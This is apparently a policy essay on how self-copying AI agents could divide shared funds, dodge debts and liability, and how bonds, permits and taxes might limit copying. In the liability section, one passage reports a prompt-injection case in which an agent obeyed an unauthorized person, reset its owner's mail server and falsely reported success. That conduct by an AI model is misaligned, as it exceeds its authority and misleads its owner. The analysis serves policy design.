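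The dual-wallet model lets copies pay their own bills while the developer still makes money. In the earlier break-even example, a copy has a surplus of 2 a day and can pay for exactly one more copy over its lifetime. A 30 percent levy on that whole surplus would cut the reproduction number from 1 to 0.7, and the lineage would shrink. In the wealth-share equation, money that goes to the developer has the same effect as money the lineage spends on something other than growth.

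Qu and colleagues apply the levy's threshold to each copy's balance separately. Suppose the levy takes 30 percent of anything above 100. A copy with 180 pays 24, but if it splits into two copies with 90 each, neither pays anything. Copying therefore saves money whenever a copy costs less than 24, even if the new copy never does any work. One threshold for the whole lineage would remove this incentive.

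The shared wallet in this model could also outlast the developer. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain keeps running after its human owner dies or loses the keys. If the copies can also draw on the second wallet, it would then become a common pool shared only by agents.

### What a per-head claim is worth

If ten members share a fund of 1,000 equally, each gets 100. If one of them then makes a copy that counts as a member, each of the eleven gets 90.91. The original and its copy together get 181.82, so their lineage's share rises from 1/10 to 2/11. The gain of about 82 comes entirely from the other nine members, who lose about 9 each.

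The copy did not have to produce anything. Copying pays as long as making the copy, and running it until the payment arrives, costs less than 82. In general,

gain from one copy = fund × (members − 1) ÷ (members × (members + 1))

When one of ten members copies itself, it and its copy together gain 82 percent of an original share. With a million members, they gain almost a full share, because the other members bear nearly all of the loss.

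Each further copy brings in less, because it also dilutes the line's own earlier claims. If a copy costs 20 and nobody else reacts, a profit-seeking line would stop at 12 members, because a thirteenth would bring in only 19.50. It would collect 571 from the fund and spend 220 on copies, leaving it with 351 instead of 100.

A copy-maximizing line might go on to 20 members. It would collect 690, spend 380 and have 310 left. Going too far costs it only 41, and it is still three times as rich as if it had never copied. The other members have already paid for most of this mistake, whereas a lineage whose copies had to live on what they earned would pay for it itself.

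If all ten lines can copy themselves, they all do, until the fund has 45 members and another copy would bring in slightly less than the 20 it costs. By then they have spent 700 on copies to divide the same 1,000, and each line is left with about 30. Every line would end up with more if none had copied, but a line that held back alone would end up with even less.

### A share that parent and copy must divide

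The gain disappears if the parent and the copy must split the parent's share. If a member with a claim of 1/10 makes a copy, each then has a claim of 1/20. Their lineage still gets 100, and the other nine members lose nothing. Copying then pays only if the copy's own earnings cover its cost.

A copy's share has to come from the member that made it. If a lineage had a fixed 100 and divided it equally among all its copies, the same problem would return on a smaller scale. Two copies would start with 50 each. If one copied itself, all three would get 33.33, so its branch would hold 66.67, a gain of 16.67 at the other's expense.

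A pool can also pay its members in proportion to what they put in. Economists have studied a closely related problem in bankruptcy, where creditors claim more than there is to share. Suppose a fund of 60 owes 80 to A and 40 to B. A could split its claim between two copies, each owed 40.

| How the fund divides the 60 | A gets with one claim of 80 | A's line gets with two claims of 40 |
|---|---|---|
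| In proportion to claims | 40 | 40 |
| Equal payments, up to the amount of each claim | 30 | 40 |
| Equal losses, up to the amount of each claim | 50 | 40 |

Equal payments let A gain by splitting, while equal losses let claimants gain by merging. Under equal losses, two creditors owed 40 each would get a total of 50 if they merged and 40 if they didn't. O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given a few other reasonable conditions, only proportional division removes the gain from both splitting and merging (recounted in Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026, *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*). Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, got the same result within a family of rules that ranges from equal payments to equal losses.

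This protection holds when claims are based on the money a member has paid in, because copying can divide that money but can't increase it. If the pool instead paid by the number of accounts or hours of running time, every copy would create a new claim, and proportional division would again reward copying.

Members could also lie about what they had paid in. Zumer and colleagues show that proportional division makes honesty the best strategy only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each falsely claimed dollar costs the claimant at least a dollar, for instance in fines. Proving a claim in court is rarely free, but it might be nearly free in a pool whose wallet records every payment.

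### Basic income for digital minds

Per-head claims could do the most harm when they apply to public payments, because the fund is large and most of the people paying into it don't copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom consider a tax-funded universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. They argue that if fast-copying digital minds had as strong a claim to it as humans, they could quickly exhaust the government's ability to pay.

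A country of one million people might pay everyone $30 a day, which is what a person there needs to live on. A copy costs $10 a day to run and $200 to make, and it has a 1 percent daily chance of failing permanently. If copies also get the $30, a copy with no job has $20 a day left after running costs. Its reproduction number is 10, and the number of copies doubles about every eight days. A single copy could have a million descendants after about 160 days, which would double the government's bill. Eight days later, the bill would be three times its original size. In practice, the supply of computers would slow this growth.

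The government could instead fix its budget at $30 million a day and divide it equally. The payment would then fall as copies multiplied, until it reached $12, which is just enough to run a copy and replace those that fail. There would then be 1.5 million copies, and each human would receive $12 a day but need $30. Shulman and Bostrom also predict that an equal payment would sink below what humans need and towards what a digital mind needs.

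Dividing the money according to who benefits most would be even worse for humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, the amount that keeps one human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

Bostrom and Shulman see two possible solutions and think some combination of them would be necessary. The government could favor humans over digital minds whose moral claims are at least as strong, or it could restrict copying. They add that any universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas one covering only humans would need them only in the very long run.

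A third possibility is to divide the original agent's entitlement among its copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this for voting, where an agent that made copies might have to share its vote with them, and the idea works for money too. Suppose the government pays the original agent $30 a day. After one copy, each instance gets $15, and if both copy themselves, each of the four gets $7.50. That no longer covers the running cost of $10 a day, so the copies need jobs. The government still pays the whole lineage $30 a day, however large it grows.

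A human child would still get a full payment, so the rule treats humans and copies differently. To judge whether such differences are fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept the same rule for humans who had the same abilities. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would soon change to stop anyone from winning elections with clones. Anyone who accepted that change would have little reason to object to a similar rule about benefits.

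The rule would be harder to enforce, because descent is difficult to prove. Where records of descent are poor, a copy could hide its parentage and apply for a full payment as a newcomer, so the rule would again allow per-head claims by anyone willing to lie.

### Pools whose members grow apart

A common pool works well as long as its members want the same things. If ten copies share a goal completely, one of them gains nothing by making another copy to take 82 from the others. They would have spent the money on the same goal anyway, so the price of the new copy would be wasted.

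Suppose, though, that a copy values its relatives' money less than money in its own branch. If it values their money at 90 percent of its own, taking 82 from them is worth about 8 to it. At 50 percent, it is worth 41. If a copy costs 20, copying becomes worthwhile once the percentage drops below about 76. A pool with equal shares can therefore be stable for a long time and then break down after a moderate change in its members' goals.

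Spore.fun gives some evidence that such changes happen. Hu and Fangting report that its agents developed different ideologies just from exposure to social media. Nobody has measured how much such changes affect an agent's willingness to share money.

When a pool is divided equally among copies, selection within the pool favors the branches of members that copy themselves to get a larger share. If the pool is private and only the lineage pays into it, the extra copies make the whole lineage poorer because they cost money and earn nothing, and the lineage eventually loses wealth share to lineages with better rules. If the pool is a public fund, outsiders pay for the copies, and the lineage that copies most can keep getting richer until the money runs out.

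Copies that pool their assets could protect themselves by switching to payments proportional to each copy's contribution, or by dividing the pool into separate accounts before the copies become too different. Either change is easier to agree on early, while every copy still expects to receive about the same amount.

### The case for paying every copy

The best argument for per-head claims is that a copy did not choose to exist. If it is a person in the moral sense, it seems unfair to leave it poor because its parent was poor or made too many copies. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a being that can divide itself in a country that sends everyone a stimulus check. If each part gets a full check, the being has an incentive to split for the money. If the parts have to share one check, they may end up in poverty even though they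 want to live separate lives. Dividing one share among the copies removes the incentive, but it leaves each copy with less because of a decision its parent made.

Schwitzgebel also argues that people who create a humanlike AI owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and largely for how well its life goes. Schwitzgebel compares this to parents' duty to their children. By the same reasoning, a copy would have a claim against the agent that made it, which that agent could meet by giving the copy an adequate endowment. But this doesn't explain why nine other members of a fund, who had no say in the copying, should pay.

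Supporting a copy is harder when its parent has nothing left to give. The copy needs help just as much, and refusing it would punish the copy for something it didn't do. A public fund could pay the copy and recover the money from the rest of the lineage, or the law could require the parent to set the money aside before copying. Either approach protects the copy without making copying profitable.

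Supporters of equal payments can also appeal to Bostrom and Shulman's own principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status does not always require equal treatment. They mention that copies from illegal mass copying might face limits on their political power, so that nobody gains by making them.

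This reply is easy to abuse. Shulman and Bostrom note that people have used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing many human groups, and they ask whether favoring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A divided share is less open to this charge than a rule that pays only humans, because it gives an agent a full claim and limits only its power to multiply that claim.

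Equal payments also spare the fund from tracing anyone's descent, but it must still count copies, which may be just as hard. In discussing the principle of one person, one vote, *Artificial Persons* (2026) expresses doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies at will. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists parallel instances of one program and dormant copies that run only now and then among the hard cases. Under a per-head rule, an agent could keep a thousand copies switched off and turn them on for the day of the payment.

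A government could avoid some of these problems by giving humans and digital minds separate funds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which humans get 0.01 percent of all resources and digital minds that are exceptionally good at turning resources into well-being get the rest. Because AI could make the world so rich, they think that share might be over 90 percent as good for humans as having everything. Elsewhere they suggest that humanity might keep a larger share, such as 10 percent.

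If each group had a fixed share, digital minds could not dilute the human fund by copying themselves. Humans could safely go on dividing their fund equally per person, since a child usually costs its parents more than the payment brings in. The digital fund would need a different rule, because under equal division the lineages that copied fastest would take most of it.

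## Assigning debts and liability among copies

How an agent divides its money among copies also affects its creditors, who can normally collect only from the party that owes the debt. Suppose an agent has 1,000 and owes a customer 800 for destroying a database. Before the customer goes to court, the agent buys a copy of itself for 20, gives it the remaining 980 and shuts itself down. The copy has the same skills, memories and clients, but the customer's claim is against the original program, which no longer runs and owns nothing.

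Under separate liability, only the copy that caused a harm or took a loan must pay, so it can avoid paying by moving its assets to another copy, unless some other rule stops it. Under lineage liability, the injured party or lender could collect from any relative with money. Human debtors also hide assets with spouses and shell companies, but they first have to find someone they trust, while an agent can make someone it trusts in a few minutes.

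### How courts follow the money

The Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, lets a creditor undo a transfer that a debtor made to cheat creditors. A creditor who can't prove that motive can still undo the transfer by showing that the debtor got too little in return and was left unable to pay its debts. The first agent got nothing in return for the 980 it gave its copy and was left unable to pay the customer, so the customer could recover the 800 from the copy.

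This remedy may not recover the money if the copy has already spent it on servers, because a seller who charged a fair price in good faith can keep it. The remedy also does little against a rich agent that gives a copy 5 and sends it to do dangerous work. The gift is legal because the parent can still pay its own debts, and the copy has only that 5 to pay for any harm it causes.

Successor liability goes further, because it passes on the debt itself. A company that buys another company's assets usually doesn't take on the seller's debts, but courts make an exception if the buyer is the same business under a new name. A copy that takes over its parent's clients and memories fits that description well. It would owe the whole debt, even if the assets it received were worth less, and would have to pay out of later earnings. But courts often apply the exception only if the old business has ended,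 so an agent might avoid it by keeping the original running on a few small jobs.

Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", making the people or companies behind a company pay its debts. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily where AI systems run the company, because new entities are so easy to start. One case they cite is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. Carlton owned ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court held that a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs could not reach Carlton's personal assets merely because the company had too little money. It treated whether the ten companies were really one business as a separate question. A lineage that put each copy into its own underfunded company would be using Carlton's arrangement, and a victim would want the court to treat the copies as one business.

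Under joint liability, each party owes the entire debt, and the creditor can collect from whichever has money. This helps when nobody can tell which copy did the harm. Arbel and colleagues mention a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test could not distinguish identical twins and neither would admit to being the father. The court ordered both to pay child support.

### The Texas two-step

Companies have already tried dividing themselves so that one part gets the assets and the other gets the injury claims. In October 2021, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary faced more than 38,000 lawsuits over ovarian cancer and more than 400 over mesothelioma, in which plaintiffs blamed talc in products such as its baby powder. Excluding future talc claims, the subsidiary was worth an estimated $61.5 billion.

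*In re LTL Management* (2023), a ruling by the federal Third Circuit appeals court, describes what the subsidiary did next. Texas law allows a company to split in two and assign each debt to one of the new companies, so that the other no longer owes it. One, a new consumer company, took nearly all the productive business. The other, LTL Management, took the talc claims, about $6 million in cash, royalty rights worth some $367 million, and a contract under which Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company would fund it. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy, which stops lawsuits against it while the case continues. The bankruptcy court extended this protection to Johnson & Johnson and hundreds of others that were not bankrupt. Critics call the split and the filing together the Texas two-step.

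The Third Circuit dismissed the bankruptcy in January 2023 because LTL was not in financial distress. The court described LTL's $61.5 billion funding contract as "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract" (quoted in Reorg, 2023). Giving up the contract would not necessarily have rescued the plan, according to the World Law Group's *United States* briefing, because creditors could have attacked that as another voidable transfer. The court left open whether such a split is improper in itself.

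Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) reports that a Texas bankruptcy judge dismissed the case of another Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, Red River Talc, in March 2025. The case was the company's third attempt to resolve the claims through bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute lists irregularities in the creditors' vote among the judge's reasons, including an unreasonably short time to vote. Johnson & Johnson (2025) then announced that it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts and reverse about $7 billion of its settlement reserve.

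Other companies have had more success with this maneuver. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, faced tens of thousands of asbestos claims and moved them into a new company called Bestwall in 2017 (HSF Kramer, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Georgia-Pacific Unit's Claimants Appeal Bankruptcy to High Court* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused in August 2025 to end Bestwall's bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) summarises a later ruling by the same court that a solvent company's two-step filing is not automatically in bad faith. One judge dissented at length. On 1 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Bestwall claimants' case (Archer, *Justices Won't Hear Challenge To 'Texas Two-Step' Ch. 11*, 2026). Whether the maneuver works therefore still depends on which court hears the case, and a lineage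 with copies in many places could choose the court.

A debtor benefits from delay even if it eventually pays. According to court filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *'Two-Step' Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices*, Georgia-Pacific's value has grown by more than $7 billion since Bestwall entered bankruptcy, and its parent company has received billions in dividends. If a debt of 800 carried no interest and were paid in nine years, a lineage earning 10 percent a year could cover it by setting aside about 339 today.

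The LTL ruling would not help the victims of a copy that really is poor. LTL lost because richer companies had promised to fund it, whereas an agent that gives a copy 5 and promises nothing more creates a debtor in real distress.

### When a copy has little to lose

Suppose a venture has a 90 percent chance of earning a copy 30 and a 10 percent chance of harming outsiders by 1,000. The average income is 27 and the average harm is 100, so the venture makes the world 73 poorer on average. Whether the copy pursues it depends on how much a court could collect.

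| Money a court can reach | Expected income | Expected payment to victims | Expected result for the lineage | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, in the copy | 27 | 0.5 | +26.5 | 99.5 |
| 100, in the copy | 27 | 10 | +17 | 90 |
| 270, in the copy | 27 | 27 | 0 | 73 |
| 1,000, in the whole lineage | 27 | 100 | −73 | 0 |

Under separate liability, a copy with 100 expects to gain 17 from the venture, and a copy with less money expects to gain more. If the lineage holds 1,000 and must pay the copy's debts, it expects to lose 73 and refuses the venture.

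Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this effect for people and firms that have too little money to pay for the harm they might do. They take too little care, engage in too many risky activities, and have little reason to buy insurance. Shavell also found that their level of care depends on whether they must pay for any harm they cause or only for harm caused by carelessness. Suppose the copy with 100 can spend 8 on a precaution that cuts the chance of harm from 10 to 5 percent, which saves outsiders 50 on average. If it must pay for any harm, the precaution lowers its expected payment by only 5, from 10 to 5, so the copy doesn't buy it. If it must pay only when it was careless, the precaution removes the whole expected payment of 10, so the copy buys it. A copy with 5 would skip the precaution under either rule.

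A copy that keeps its earnings becomes more careful as it gets richer. If it starts with 100 and earns 30 from each success, it would stop the risky activity after six successes, because the risk of losing the 280 it then had would outweigh the income from continuing. Its lineage could keep it going by having it send each 30 to a relative, so that it never had more than 100 to lose. Victims might recover those payments as voidable transfers, on the grounds that the copy had kept too little for the risks it was running, but they would have to find the money first.

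Separate liability can change which lineages get rich. Suppose lineage A does only safe work that earns 10 percent per period, while lineage B splits its wealth among copies that hold 100 each and sends every copy on the venture each period. If we ignore the price of copies and assume that ventures never run out and fail independently, B's expected growth is 17 percent per period. If both start with 1,000, after 20 periods A has about 6,700 and B can expect about 23,100, or 77 percent of their combined wealth. Outsiders have lost about 117,000 in uncompensated damage, more than five times what B gained.

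Separate liability makes heavy copying a good investment for B, even if B does not want copies for their own sake, because each copy gives it another account that limits its losses. Under lineage liability, B would have a 65 percent chance of at least one failure in the first period alone, and a single failure would cost it most of its money.

### Why separate accounts are still useful

Company law limits owners' liability and also protects a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) consider the second function more important, because owners could hardly arrange it by contract. They would need the agreement of every personal creditor of every owner. This separation of assets also means that someone who lends to the company has to examine only the company.

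Separate liability also benefits an agent's clients. A client who hires one copy can check that copy's balance and ask for a deposit. Under full lineage liability, the copy could lose its money halfway through the job because another copy in its lineage had lost a lawsuit.

A pedestrian hit by a copy's delivery robot, unlike a lender, had no chance to check the copy's balance first. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman argued that shareholders should pay for injuries their company causes to outsiders, in proportion to their stakes. A similar rule for agents would limit contract debts to the copy that signed but let accident victims collect from its whole lineage. Each copy in the lineage could contribute in proportion to its wealth, so that splitting one account into two would not reduce the total.

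### Borrowing to buy a copy

Separate liability works better for loans than for accidents because lenders choose whom they deal with. Separate liability also affects how fast a lineage can grow. The copies in the earlier example each cost 200, earn 3 a day after expenses and have a 1 percent daily chance of failing, so without loans their lineage grows by 0.5 percent a day.

Now suppose a lender puts up 160 of the 200, only the new copy owes the loan, and the debt stays at 160 until the copy fails. The lender loses everything on a failure, so it must charge at least 1 percent of 160, or 1.60 a day. Leaving out ordinary interest, the copy has 1.40 a day left, but the lineage needs only 40 for the next copy:

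growth per day = 1.40 ÷ 40 − 1% = 2.5%

A lineage that borrows four-fifths of the price of each copy grows five times as fast as one that doesn't borrow, doubling in about 28 days instead of 139. It also shrinks five times as fast when business is bad. If each copy clears only 1.90 a day, a lineage without loans shrinks by 0.05 percent a day and one with loans by 0.25 percent.

If only the copy owes the loan, the lender must estimate whether the copy will pay for itself. A careful lender would not lend 160 to a copy expected to net 100 over its lifetime, so lineages that maximize copies would have to fund their least profitable copies themselves. If the parent owes the loan, or both do, the lender may check only whether the parent is rich. The parent then bears the loss on a bad copy, which limits its wealth but doesn't stop it from making more copies until its money runs out.

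Failures that happen together are harder for lenders to absorb. A marketplace that bans one agent will probably ban all its copies on the same day, and a lender with a thousand loans to those copies would lose nearly all of them at once. A parent's promise to pay its copies' debts would then be worth little, because the parent would probably have lost its income too.

A lender could seize the copy's balance, the money its clients owe it and any prepaid server time. The copy's program is poor collateral because the parent can start another one. A lender would probably either require clients to pay into an account the lender controls or hold one of two keys that the copy needs to spend money.

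Loans within a lineage are another way to strip assets. Suppose a parent gives a copy 5 and lends it 95, secured by the copy's assets. If the copy causes someone 1,000 in losses, the parent collects its 95 first and the victim gets 5. The lineage risked only 5, although the copy appeared to have 100 at risk. US bankruptcy courts can move an insider's claim behind those of other creditors if the insider behaved unfairly. A law for agents could do this to every loan from within the lineage, whether or not the lender behaved unfairly.

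### A copy that starts life in debt

A copy that starts out owing money, as the copy of Hanson's uploaded lawyer might, has to repay a loan it had no separate chance to refuse. If copies are persons in the moral sense, this looks a lot like bonded labor.

The United Nations' 1956 convention on slavery defines debt bondage broadly enough to cover something similar. The definition includes cases where a debtor pledges the work of someone under their control, if the value of the work does not reduce the debt or the work has no defined limit. The copy in the loan example pays 1.60 a day until it fails, but its debt stays at 160. If it also repaid 0.80 a day, it would clear the debt after 200 days, but only about 13 percent of copies would last that long.

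If the parent owes the loan that funds a copy, the copy doesn't start out bound by debt, though the lineage would grow more slowly if lenders trusted the parent less than the copy's future income. If the copy owes the loan, the law could limit how long it must pay and cancel what remains after that, but lenders would then charge more or lend less. If a copy is only a tool, it has no interest in being free, and the loan is ordinary business finance. Since nobody can yet say which copies are persons, lawmakers might prefer to let only parents borrow.

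### When relatives become strangers

Lineage liability can fail to deter a copy that cares only about itself, despite the 73-point loss in the earlier example. Suppose the lineage's 1,000 belongs to ten copies with 100 each, and one of them considers the venture. If the venture fails, the court empties all ten accounts, but that copy loses only 100, the same as under separate liability. It therefore still expects to gain 17. The rule shifts the other 900 of the loss from the victims to the nine other copies without preventing the harm.

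The copy refuses only if it values its relatives' money at more than about 19 percent of its own. Lineage liability therefore works well on new copies that share a goal and poorly on older ones whose goals have diverged. Shared liability gives relatives a reason to monitor one another, but a copy can't easily monitor thousands of them.

A copy can do harm without being reckless. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, cites success rates of 50 to 84 percent for attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The paper also describes a case in which someone without authority pressed an agent to delete a confidential email. The agent reset its owner's local mail server and reported success, although the email was still on the provider's system. Under lineage liability, relatives that had no contact with the attacker could have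 to pay for damage like this.

The rule also gives lineages a reason to hide who is related to whom. Qu and colleagues note that agents may change so much over generations that a harmful act becomes difficult to trace to its source, and some lineages would make it harder on purpose. In the example, a copy with hidden relatives has an expected gain of 17. If the court finds the relatives, it takes their 900 as well. The venture remains profitable for the lineage unless the court finds the relatives at least 19 percent of the time. A fine for hiding would add no deterrence here, because a lineage that the court finds has already lost all its money.

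### Insurance and separate funds

Compulsory insurance could pay victims without involving relatives. An insurer that knew about the venture would charge at least 100 to cover it, and no copy, whether it has 5 or 5,000, would pay that for an average income of 27. Insurance can therefore correct the incentives of copies that are too poor to fear a lawsuit.

Insurance works much less well if the insurer can't tell copies apart. Suppose one copy in ten takes the venture, the rest do safe work that earns 10, and everyone pays the average premium of 10. The careful copies are left with nothing, while each reckless one expects to keep 17. The reckless copies multiply, the premium rises, and careful copies leave the market. An insurer would need access to each copy's activity records and the right to cancel its cover quickly. If the copies are nearly identical, the insurer would at least have plenty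 of data on how often they cause accidents.

Ramos-Zaga would combine insurance with a segregated fund, money set aside for an agent's victims. The agent's deployer would pay into the fund according to the agent's powers and how much it deals with outsiders. A human, not the agent, would manage the fund. Victims would collect first from the fund and the insurance, and the model's provider and the deployer would pay the rest according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Ramos-Zaga compares this arrangement with Roman law, under which a slave who ran a business had a separate fund, the *peculium*, and the owner was liable to creditors only up to its value.

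Critics of such schemes worry that deployers would use the fund to avoid liability. Ramos-Zaga responds that deployers would remain liable once the fund ran out, and would be directly liable if they had skipped available safeguards. Qu and colleagues also want the people who enable or profit from an agent to remain liable, because treating the agent as a full legal person could let them shift the harm onto others. But when one copy buys the next, the deployer is another agent. If no human can be found further back, the money has to come from the lineage.

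### Liability that fades with divergence

A law could also make relatives fully liable at first and reduce their share with time since they separated from the copy. Suppose the share halves every 100 days. If the relatives in the example separated from the copy 200 days ago, they owe a quarter of the 900 that it can't pay, and the lineage still loses 5.5 on average from the venture. After 300 days they owe an eighth, and the lineage gains 5.75 on average.

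A lineage could therefore wait about 240 days and then start gambling. Restarting the waiting period whenever money passes between relatives would make this harder. A copy that stopped exchanging money with its relatives would eventually stop being responsible for them, but any that received its profits would stay liable for its harms. The rule would also cover a copy that grew rich enough to be careful and then split its money so that each half had less to lose, because the two halves would be new relatives, each fully liable for the other.

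The clock would miss copies that share a goal but make no payments to each other. Each copy could spend its winnings on that goal and leave its victims unpaid. A court would need evidence other than payments to show that the copies were working together.

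## Setting financial conditions on copying

A court can collect for a harm only after it has happened, and by then the copy may have spent its money or passed it on. A law could instead make an agent pay or set aside money before it starts a copy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who can get a baby every few minutes, and suggest two such conditions for them. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits to have children. Otherwise, they argue, a few people would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, which would soon bankrupt any welfare system.

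Bostrom and Shulman add that whoever creates a digital mind may lack the sympathy that parents normally feel, especially if the creator is a company or a state. They conclude that the law must prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives.

### A bond of 90 on a copy that costs 10

The parent deposits a bond with a government or bank, which can use it to pay the copy's bills and debts. When the copy stops running, the parent gets back whatever is left.

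Take a copy that costs 10 and returns 15 percent a period, with a bond of 90 that earns 5 percent. Each copy now ties up 100, and the income on that 100 is

10 × 15% + 90 × 5% = 1.5 + 4.5 = 6

Wealth tied up in copying therefore grows at 6 percent per period instead of 15, so it doubles in about 12 periods instead of 5.

How much a bond slows a lineage depends on how rich the lineage already is. In the table below, ordinary savings also earn 5 percent, each lineage can find well-paid work for at most 100 copies, and each chooses the number of copies that earns it the most. In the last column, a fee replaces the bond. Each copy pays 0.01 a period for every copy in its lineage, so each pays 0.05 in a lineage of five and 0.50 in a lineage of 50.

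| Lineage's wealth | No condition | Bond of 90 per copy | Rising fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 copies, grows 15% | No copies, grows 5% | 5 copies, grows 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 copies, grows 15% | 10 copies, grows 6% | 50 copies, grows 7.5% |
| 50,000 | 100 copies, grows 5.2% | 100 copies, grows 5.2% | 50 copies, grows 5.05% |

The bond costs the richest lineage nothing, because it only moves 9,000 of savings between two accounts that both pay 5 percent. Without a bond, the two poorer lineages at first grow almost three times as fast as the richest. They never catch up, because each can find well-paid work for only 100 copies, but the richest lineage goes from having 50 times as much wealth as the middle one to about 17 times as much. With the bond, the poorer lineages at first grow about as fast as the richest, so the bond helps preserve the existing concentration of wealth. The rising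 fee hardly affects a lineage with five copies but halves the number of copies in a lineage with 100.

A lineage that has 50,000 and tries to make as many copies as possible would go well past 100, even if the extra copies only covered their running costs. With no condition, it could buy 5,000 copies. The bond would limit it to 500, but the lineage would still get richer because the money in the bonds would keep earning 5 percent. The rising fee would limit it to about 490 copies, which would use up its entire income and stop it from getting richer.

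A bond can also limit a lineage's share of wealth if it pays less than other investments. If those earn 10 percent, the wealth of a lineage with all its money in bonded copies grows at 6 percent, while a patient investor's grows at 10. In the earlier example, that gap cut a lineage's share from a half to a third in 20 periods. But the same bond would stop investors from making copies that return 15 percent on their own, because the copy and bond together return only 6 percent. To keep those copies worthwhile, the bond would have to pay about 9.5 percent.

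### Endowments, registration and flat fees

A compulsory minimum endowment belongs to the copy, which can use the money to pay bills while looking for work. It limits copying less than a bond does, because the same money can start one copy after another. If the minimum is 90, a parent with 190 can make ten copies, provided each returns its 90 before the parent makes the next. Bonds for ten copies would require 1,000. If a law forbade copies to give their endowments away, an endowment would work much like a bond.

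Arbel and colleagues rely partly on registration costs to keep agents from forming too many A-corps, but registration can be cheap. According to earlier legal work quoted in *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper on the risks of giving AI legal personhood, forming a company takes as little as an hour and $70 in some places. In the break-even example, a copy cost 200 and earned just enough surplus over its lifetime to pay for one more. A charge of 70 per copy would lower the reproduction number to 0.74, and the lineage would shrink. But if each copy earned a surplus of 3 a day instead of 2, the reproduction number would be 1.11 and the lineage would still grow. Registration is also charged per company, so a company with a thousand copies would pay only seven cents per copy.

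A flat fee for every copy avoids that problem but can drive out profit-seeking buyers. For the copy that costs 10 and returns 1.5 a period, a one-off fee of more than 20 makes savings at 5 percent the better investment, so profit-seeking lineages stop copying. A copy-maximizing lineage keeps buying, though it buys fewer copies. Its share of wealth falls, but its share of headcount may rise because it is now the only buyer.

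### Permits that lineages can or cannot sell

A quota makes copies scarce, which makes the permits valuable. In the earlier crowded market, growth stopped at 500 copies, when each copy had no money left after covering its running costs and replacements. With only 250 permits, each copy would earn about 14.90 a day, spend about 10.40 on running costs and save 2 for replacements, leaving 2.50. If the government gave the permits to existing lineages, those lineages would collect a total of 625 a day and newcomers could not compete for the work. Auctioning the permits would instead give most of that money to the public.

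*The Anti-Chain Store Movement in the United States, 1927-1940* (Harper, 1981) reports that European governments restricted shops in a similar way in the 1930s. Switzerland, for instance, required a permit to open or enlarge a chain store. Few European countries had many chains, so the controls mostly affected small independent shops. Many American merchants opposed any licensing because they expected politicians to reward supporters with the licences.

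If lineages can sell their permits, a lineage that maximizes copies can outbid everyone else. It might pay 3 a day for each permit that brings in 2.50, and hold all 250 permits at a loss of 125 a day. It would then have every copy, while the sellers grew richer at its expense.

Equal quotas that nobody can sell limit how many copies each lineage can have. But a rich lineage that has used up its quota can invest in land, shares or power plants, so wealth can still concentrate.

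### Taxes on wealth and computing power

A flat wealth tax does not change any lineage's share of total wealth, because it takes the same fraction from each. If one lineage's wealth grows at 10 percent per period and the others' at 6 percent, a tax would have to take about 3.6 percent of the faster lineage's wealth every period, and nothing from the others, to stop it from pulling ahead. A higher rate above a threshold could do this if the threshold applied to the lineage's combined wealth.

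Even a tax that limits wealth share may not affect copying. If it taxes copies and savings at the same rate, it gives an agent no reason to prefer one to the other. But copies are harder to value than cash. A lineage with 1,000 in cash would pay 20 under a 2 percent tax, but if it spent it all on 100 copies and the tax office valued them at nothing, it would pay nothing. A wealth tax that undervalues copies would therefore encourage copying, and bank balances would fall just before each assessment as the number of copies rose.

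A tax on computing power is easier to collect, because the government can charge the companies that sell it. If the running cost of 10 a day in the break-even example is all computing, a 10 percent tax halves the reproduction number. A one-off fee would have to be 200, as much as the price of the copy itself, to have the same effect. But the tax would also fall on people who use AI for medicine or schoolwork, and it would raise less from each copy as programs needed less computing to do the same work.

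| Condition | Does it limit headcount share? | Does it limit wealth share? |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | Yes, most of all for poor lineages | Only if it pays less than other investments |
| Minimum endowment | Only if the copy can't give it away | No |
| Equal quota, not for sale | Yes | No |
| Tradable permits | No, they only limit the total | Only for lineages that overpay |
| Flat fee or registration charge | No, and may raise it for copy-maximizing lineages | Yes, for lineages that copy at a loss |
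| Fee that rises with lineage size | Yes | Yes, for lineages with many copies |
| Wealth tax, one rate | No | No |
| Wealth tax above a threshold | No | Yes |
| Tax on computing power | Only for lineages with thin margins and few savings | Yes, for lineages that copy at a loss |

### What happened when states taxed chain stores

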